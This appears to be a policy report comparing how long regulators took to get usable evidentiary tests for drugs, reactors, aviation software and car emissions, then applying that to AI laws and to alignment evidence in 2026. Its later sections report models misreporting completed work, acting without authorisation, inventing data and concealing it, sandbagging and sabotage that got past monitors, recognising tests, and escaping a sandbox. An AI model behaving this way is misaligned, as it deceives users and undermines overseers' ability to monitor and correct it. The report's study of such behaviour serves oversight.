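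Volkswagen's use of software was more deliberate. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable analysers attached to their tailpipes. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed the standard test in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road as well, so neither diesel engines nor the portable analysers alone could explain the gap.

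Regulators asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical problems and offered a software recall in December 2014, but California's follow-up tests showed the cars were still far over the limit. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. The EPA made the case public on 18 September.

Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. A car on rollers follows a published speed trace and nobody needs to steer it, so tests were easy to detect, much as some AI models can recognise an evaluation. The rest of the time, the software turned the pollution controls down, and nitrogen oxide emissions were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen had sold about 480,000 of these cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide. In January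 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

The EPA kept its test, but a week after the announcement it told manufacturers that it might also test their cars under other, unspecified conditions that drivers could reasonably meet. The better date for the correction is 1996, when the agency rewrote the standard. Counting only a correction prompted by cheating would move the date to 2015, nearly forty-five years after the mandate.

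European regulators changed the standard to require a road test. The European Commission's scientists had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, and officials had begun designing the test before the scandal. It has applied to new types of car in the European Union since September 2017 and to nearly all new cars since September 2019. A driver takes the car through towns, country roads and motorways for 90 to 120 minutes with a portable emissions analyser on board. Traffic, weather and the driver's habits vary from one trip to the next, so a manufacturer cannot program a car to match a fixed driving pattern.

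The same variation makes the result less exact, and portable analysers are less precise than laboratory ones, so the EU set the road limit higher than the laboratory limit, at first by a factor of 2.1. A diesel car limited to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory could emit 168 on the road. The EU later cut the factor to 1.5, which allowed 120. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had in effect raised a limit that lawmakers had set. They won in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned the judgment in 2022, ruling that the cities had no right to bring the case.

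## AI laws passed before their technical standards

Congress gave the EPA 180 days to publish an exhaust test, and the agency met the deadline because engineers had already spent years measuring how people drove. The European Commission also tried to start the technical work early. In May 2023, a year before lawmakers adopted the AI Act, it asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for risky AI systems by April 2025. By autumn 2026 they had completed one standard, and lawmakers had postponed the duties that depended on the others.

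### What companies must show under the AI Act

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, so the gap between the law and its standards starts then. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and policing. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Before selling a high-risk AI system, a company must show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements are general. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify how often a program that ranks job applicants may be wrong. Congress used the word "adequate" in a similarly general way in the 1962 drug law.

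Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts them, and the European Commission then checks that each one reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", so authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in another way, but then it has to argue its own case, much like an aircraft maker that rejected DO-178.

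### The missed dates

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the standards, which they aimed to have available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They asked their joint committee to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of its experts. When the committee met in Copenhagen the following month, the Commission was still pressing for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue standards". The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's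 *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not go out to national members for comment until May 2026, thirteen months after the original deadline for the finished set.

The one completed standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision recognising it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It gives a presumption of conformity with only Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Like much of DO-178B, it therefore concerns how a company organises its work, and an applicant could meet it without learning whether its AI system was accurate enough.

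High-risk AI does not yet seem to have a usable test. EN 18286, the standard for Article 17, was recognized twenty-eight months after the Act and could be counted as the first. But no regulator will enforce Article 17 before December 2027, and the standards for most of the other requirements are still drafts.

### The 2026 postponement

High-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Six days before the first date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It delayed the duties for the first group by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and for the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028.

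The preamble to the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the standards were late, as were the alternative guidance for companies and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs more than lawmakers thought justified. In this report's terms, the EU postponed a mandate because the evidentiary standard was missing. The US Congress also postponed car emissions limits in the 1970s, but it did so because cars that could meet the limits weren't ready, even though the test was.

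The new dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because the amendment does not delay the duties until the standards are ready. Fixed dates keep pressure on the drafters, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to prove compliance without an agreed method, as American drug makers did after 1962.

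AI systems already on sale get easier treatment than old drugs did. Congress ordered the FDA to review every drug approved since 1938, whereas most high-risk AI systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit of a model in time, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch early, although an AI system that never changes would soon be out of date.

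Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed those demands without reducing them. The extra months will help if the drafters of the standards only lacked time, but much less if experts cannot agree on what makes a system acceptable. The missed deadlines are consistent with either explanation.

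Outsiders have trouble telling which it is. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the standards process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters more because the two standards bodies gave the most delayed drafts to a small group in October 2025.

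### An interim code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and their developers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Nobody has written harmonised standards for these evaluations, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to.

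The EU AI Act lets developers use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts drafted the code, which appeared in July 2025, about ten weeks later than the Act required. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment describes codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to approve them through a formal legal act.

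The Atomic Energy Commission's interim criteria of 1971 are the closest precedent, since they too applied to products that were already running. But those criteria set numerical limits, while under the code each developer defines its own levels of risk and justifies what it will accept. Regulators can check whether the developer followed that procedure.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered model safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations. Developers must answer truthfully or risk a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The answers could inform a later standard.

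### American states: evidence that companies define

California first considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a shutdown mechanism and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the legal publication Lawfare, he objected that it was too broad and poorly suited to fast-changing technology. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report led to a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

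SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have revenue above $500 million and train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. According to DLA Piper (2025), the framework includes the company's thresholds for considering a model capable of catastrophic harm, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its approach to national and international standards. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model.

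The company therefore decides what counts as evidence. If it commits to adding safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through eight of ten steps in making a dangerous pathogen, California can penalise it for ignoring that threshold but cannot order it to use five steps instead. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general write rules on the law's definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators replaced this power with recommendations from the Department of Technology, which legislators need not adopt.

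SB 53 requires a developer to describe its safety work before releasing a model, but the developer does not have to convince anyone that the work was good enough. The law therefore does not quite meet the definition of a mandate used for drugs and reactors.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this design. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could entrench ineffective rules and waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence now, while officials gain the means to check it and legislators learn what to require later. That would reverse the order of 1962, when the demand for proof came first.

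The plan depends on the checking, and the report concedes that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Because companies choose their own methods, two frameworks may be too different to compare, and publishing both would not show which was better. The report recommends deciding early how detailed frameworks should be. It is also not a neutral source on the approach. One coauthor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state report that first proposed it and has since joined Anthropic, which the law covers.

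When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

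The amendments addressed Hochul's objection partly by leaving the details to an agency. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California has no equivalent. If the New York office finds published frameworks too vague, it may be able to require particular evidence without a new statute, roughly as the FDA did when it defined a well-controlled study in 1970. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can also approve federal rules as an alternative for incident reports.

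Illinois goes furthest on outside checking. Its law, SB 315, introduces annual independent audits from 2028, which Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes as compliance audits. Such audits check whether a company has met its obligations. If the main obligation is to follow its own framework, a developer with weak thresholds could pass every year. The audits would still catch a company that promised tests and never ran them.

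### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI by the start of December. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this arrangement does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Congress could still require licences, but agencies cannot use this arrangement to impose them on their own.

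The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model, and information about its training and safety tests, before first release and after substantial changes. The agency would have thirty days, with a possible extension of thirty more, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

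A developer could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the reviewers' judgement would serve as the standard, much as expert opinion did in early reactor licensing. But if the government missed the deadline for its review, the developer could go ahead, as drug companies could under the 1938 law. A developer would therefore benefit if its model was slow to test. The deadline does protect companies from an agency that never decides, which is a real risk when there is no agreed test.

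Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also replace state rules on these subjects.

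Lori Trahan, the leading Democrat on the bill, is rewriting it. Her outline of 19 November would keep stricter state laws in place. It would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, so Trahan's version may matter more when the new Congress meets in January, although any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

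The proposed AI Kill Switch Act addresses what happens when a developer loses control of an AI system. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes. An incident would count only if it happened outside "structured testing". The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That break-in might not count, because it began during an internal test.

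Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. A federal judge could then suspend the model. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

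### Months allowed, and the missing question of alignment

The table rounds to whole months and counts from adoption or signature unless it says otherwise.

| Instrument | Who defines the evidence | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, sensitive uses | CEN and CENELEC, with a Commission check | 42 months, originally 26 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | CEN and CENELEC, with a Commission check | 50 months, originally 38 |
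| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, within the code of practice | 14 months before duties began; no request yet for a standard |
| California SB 53 | Developers | 3 months before duties began |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers, and the new state office if it writes rules | 9 months from the final text |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors check compliance | About 13 months left in December 2026 |
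| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Department of Homeland Security | 3 months for the rules |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Commerce Department rules and NSA reviewers | 1 or 2 months to review each model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unsettled during the rewrite | Unsettled |

Only the AI Act figures measure the time standards bodies have to write a technical standard, and they understate it because the Commission requested the standards thirteen months before the Act was adopted. The California and New York figures measure the time companies have to prepare their own documents, which a company can do quickly because no one else has to agree to them.

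None of these laws or bills requires a developer to prove that a model is aligned. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems concern whether a system is fit for a particular use, such as screening job applicants. The NSA would examine what a model can do, not how it tends to behave.

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and a developer's framework must cover the danger that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Developers must also tell the state if a model deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer that has not looked hard for such behaviour will have little to report. Anthropic's draft also covers models that evade their developers' controls, but would let a court act only when the danger was imminent.

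The European code commits developers who sign it to describe how they intend a model to behave, as GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes. A test of alignment would need such a description, and an evaluator could compare the model's behaviour with it, at least under test conditions.

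## What regulators could accept today as evidence that a model is aligned

If a law required proof of alignment tomorrow, a large developer would have many documents to submit, because companies already write similar ones for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the company's duties under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, for the risk that a model gets around oversight, to some models that the company uses only internally.

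A licence for one model would need evidence about that model. The applicant could offer tests of its behaviour, its written reasoning, studies of its internal workings, reports by outside auditors, and a safety case that combines these into one argument.

### Tests of behaviour

Testers can give a model thousands of tasks and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI described such a test in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

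A ratio between two models does not tell a regulator how often the newer one misbehaves, and even a perfect score would leave a lot of room. If a model got through 54,000 tasks without a single flag, testers could be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about

3 ÷ 54,000 = 1 in 18,000

tasks. If users then gave it 10 million tasks a day (an invented figure), that limit would still allow more than 500 incidents a day.

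The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, and small differences can matter. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20% when a prompt's formatting changed but its meaning did not. Longer tasks bring new problems too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on problems for a long time. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring access.

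Two testers can also rank the same models differently. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Both findings may be right, since the tests used different tasks and safeguards. But a licensing law would have to specify which test counts, and Astra might pass one and fail the other.

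### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, undermines behavioural tests more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported measuring it during one experimental OpenAI training run. The model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 2% of cases early in the run and 20.6% by the end. This awareness increased through training, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test.

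Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, testers will measure a rate of

1% × (1 − *a*).

At 2% recognition they would measure 0.98%, and at 20.6% they would measure 0.79%, which is not far below the true rate. At 95% they would measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. On these assumptions, the level of recognition that Apollo and OpenAI found distorts an average only slightly, and the concern is that recognition will keep rising.

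The assumptions are generous, though. Tests for the most serious misbehaviour tend to be the most contrived, so those may be the ones a model recognises. Testers could discard the tests a model recognised if they knew which ones they were, but they mostly know only when the model writes that it recognised one, so the measured share of recognised tests is a minimum.

OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set thresholds beyond which further work stops, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A regulator could use such a threshold to decide when to stop trusting an applicant's test results. The threshold would still depend on detecting recognition that doesn't show in a model's output.

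### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has treated behavioural tests as enough evidence to stop a release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not, because the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of two faults. The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

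Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also quotes her as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. The model had become less "lazy" about hard tasks, and Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorised behaviour. Users want both, so a single alignment score would not have shown this trade-off.

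The episode is evidence that a leading developer will give up a release because of alignment tests. But OpenAI set the standard itself and could have changed it. Customers would also have noticed and disliked the faults. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that deceived people in ways they never noticed would be a harder case, because the company's commercial interest would not favor withholding it.

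### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read these steps, which sometimes reveal misbehaviour. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* summarises six reports of misbehaviour that OpenAI published on 16 September. In one case a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. Someone who saw only the finished answer might have found the numbers plausible.

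Incriminating statements in a model's written reasoning are strong evidence against it, but their absence is only weak evidence of alignment, because a model need not write down everything that affects what it does. OpenAI reported in September that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. In the model card, a document it publishes about each model, OpenAI calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

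OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. But to the extent that OpenAI's flagging system relies on what a model writes, Astra's lower count could reflect either better behaviour or less visible misbehaviour. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

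Design choices could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

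Training can also spoil this evidence. If the AI graders that score a model during training can see its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training of recent models, and argued that this had done no damage. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reviewed the argument and mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. A ban on such grading would be one of the easier rules for a regulator to enforce, because an inspector could check compliance in the training records. The ban would help keep the reasoning trustworthy, but it would not show that the model was aligned.

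### Looking inside the model

Developers can record everything that happens inside a model as it runs, although they understand little of it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses programs called activation classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

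A regulator would want to know how often such a classifier errs. Suppose a model takes a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which only about 10 would be real. That classifier is useful to a company that can investigate every alarm, but its results are much weaker as proof of alignment. Engineers generally train classifiers on examples of behaviour they already know to be bad, so a lack of alarms can't rule out a kind of misalignment that nobody thought to include.

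Mathematical proof would be more convincing, but it works only for tiny systems. Researchers have formally verified properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a modern language model has. They instead propose a sampling method that perturbs the inputs at random, measures how close the network comes to a wrong answer, and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate.

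They demonstrate this method on an automatic braking system, where it suits the problem. The method treats failures as random events, as aviation engineers do, and explicitly excludes deliberate attacks from outside. A misaligned model could misbehave selectively, so its failures would not be random either. Its measured failure rate could then be low even if it fails often in the situations that matter most.

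### Outside audits

Most of this evidence comes from the company that wants the licence. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts check it, with access to confidential information such as training processes, model internals and staff interviews. It grades audits by how much confidence they justify.

| AI Assurance Level | What auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on the company's information and report mainly on one system | The best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
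| AAL-2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the top level would not fully settle whether a model is aligned. It would establish that the company was not misleading its auditors, but an honest company can be wrong about its own model. Audit results also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their systems. The paper therefore recommends that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

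Several of its coauthors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the proposal, but they also know the current arrangements well. They write that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers who grant deeper access can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research went further in a recent pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which they reported on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

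The reviewers found real faults, which is the best argument for outside review. But they were examining the systems that monitor the models, and even a flawless result would not have shown whether the models were aligned. The fixes are also unverified, and a regulator issuing licences would need someone to check them.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, are more pessimistic about the whole arrangement. They compare AI companies with NASA before the Challenger disaster and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because each release without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve. AI companies define, run and enforce the tests meant to restrain them, and they also accumulate the expertise needed to check those tests. Barkett and colleagues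 want evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access. They acknowledge that their three cases all ended in disaster, and so show how such drift happens but not how often.

Auditors may have more success checking limits on how a company works. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This approach would resemble DO-178B and would also lack an established link between a good process and a safe result.

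### Safety cases

A safety case would have to supply that link. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for decisions about both developing and deploying a system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about using them for frontier AI as "nascent".

OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases on the day it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it writes that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave unexpectedly at each new level of capability.

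Its guidelines ask for alignment tests, worst-case stress tests, containment, monitoring, written dissents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They cover only this stage of training, not the release of a finished model. Thezvi thinks following all of them would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He objects to relying on lists of known risks and wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even when something stops it.

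An applicant's argument could take two routes. It could claim that the model would not misbehave, or that the model could do little harm if it did. The second claim depends on several layers of protection. Suppose a model attempts something unauthorised in 1 run out of 100, the sandbox (a sealed computing environment) fails to contain 1 attempt in 100, and the monitors miss 1 escape in 10. The chance of an undetected escape is then

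0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000 per run.

As in reactor safety analysis, multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if each one is calculated given that the earlier safeguards have failed. A model capable enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitors, which would make the true risk higher than the product of separate estimates.

An incident on 20 September tested both layers. A research model in training that was supposed to work offline exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. A safety case that relied on this rule would apparently have assumed that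 the run would stop about two hours sooner than it did.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But during research it relies heavily on sandboxes and keeps models off the live internet "because we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It adds that alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access. A licence applicant would therefore rely most on its evidence of alignment at release, when containment is weakest and the licensing authority would be deciding.

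### None of the three dates yet

Alignment has neither a first usable test nor a settled standard, so no standard could have undergone a major correction. Strictly, the lag between mandate and accepted evidence has not begun, because no legislature has adopted an alignment mandate.

The closest candidate for a usable test is the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, but OpenAI applied it to its own product. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi. A standard from that body would not count either until a regulator held applicants to it, as the FAA did with DO-178. A settled standard seems even further away. OpenAI and the UK institute disagreed on how well Astra stayed within its limits, and OpenAI wrote in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much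 longer.

A regulator could now introduce a test that would rule out some misaligned models. It could publish a list of disqualifying results, such as lying to users about completed work or acting without authorisation, and refuse any model that produced them too often in a set of unpublished tests. That rule might well have excluded GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that passed would get its licence because the testers had found too few disqualifying results to refuse it, which would not prove that it was aligned.

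## The gaps compared: how long, and why

Drugs, nuclear power, aviation software and car emissions all have dates for a usable test, a settled standard and a correction, but nobody can yet date any of these for alignment. The table orders the fields by how long they took to get a usable test, starting with the soonest, and gives the years from each mandate in brackets.

| Field | Mandate | First usable test | Settled standard | Major correction |
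|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | December 1970 | June 1971 (0.5) | 1975 (about 4) | October 1996 (25.8) |
| Drugs | October 1962 | May 1970 (7.6) | June 1973 (10.7) | September 2007 (45.0) |
| Aviation software | April 1970 | September 1982 (12.4) | December 1992 (22.6) | December 2011 (41.7) |
| Nuclear power | August 1954 | June 1971 (16.8) | January 1974 (19.3) | September 1988 (34.0) |

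The slowest field took more than thirty times as long as the fastest to produce a usable test, but the longest lag to a major correction was less than twice the shortest. The figures for cars show that getting a test early did not mean finding its flaws early.

The weakest date in the table is the one for aviation's correction. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) explains that the industry thought the old standard had struck the right balance and wanted to update it "without raising the bar". Anyone who counts only revisions that made the software standard stricter would leave that cell empty.

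### Other starting points

The starting dates are open to argument because a mandate can be in force for years before anyone needs the missing test. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973) recounts that Congress gave the makers of older drugs two years after the 1962 law to gather evidence, during which the FDA could not withdraw those drugs as ineffective. Nuclear regulators relied on containment buildings until October 1967, when their task force reported that a melting core might breach them. According to Aviation Today (2005), airborne software arrived in the 1970s, and regulators came to need guidance on it at the end of that decade. For cars, the starting date could be earlier, because Congress ordered the first federal exhaust limits in 1965.

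| Field | Alternative start | First usable test | Settled standard | Major correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | October 1967 | 3.7 years | 6.2 | 20.9 |
| Aviation software | About 1978 | About 4 | About 14 | About 33 |
| Drugs | October 1964 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 43.0 |
| Car emissions | 1965 | About 6 | About 9 | About 31 |

The ranking for the first usable test is reversed, with nuclear power fastest and cars slowest. But the four lags differ by only about two years, so the ranking means little. Regulators may need four to six years once the lack of a test becomes a practical problem. This pattern is only rough, because the four dates mark different kinds of event and the date for aviation is a guess within a decade. The figure for cars also overstates the wait, since federal limits applied to 1968 models and officials must have had some way of measuring exhaust before 1971.

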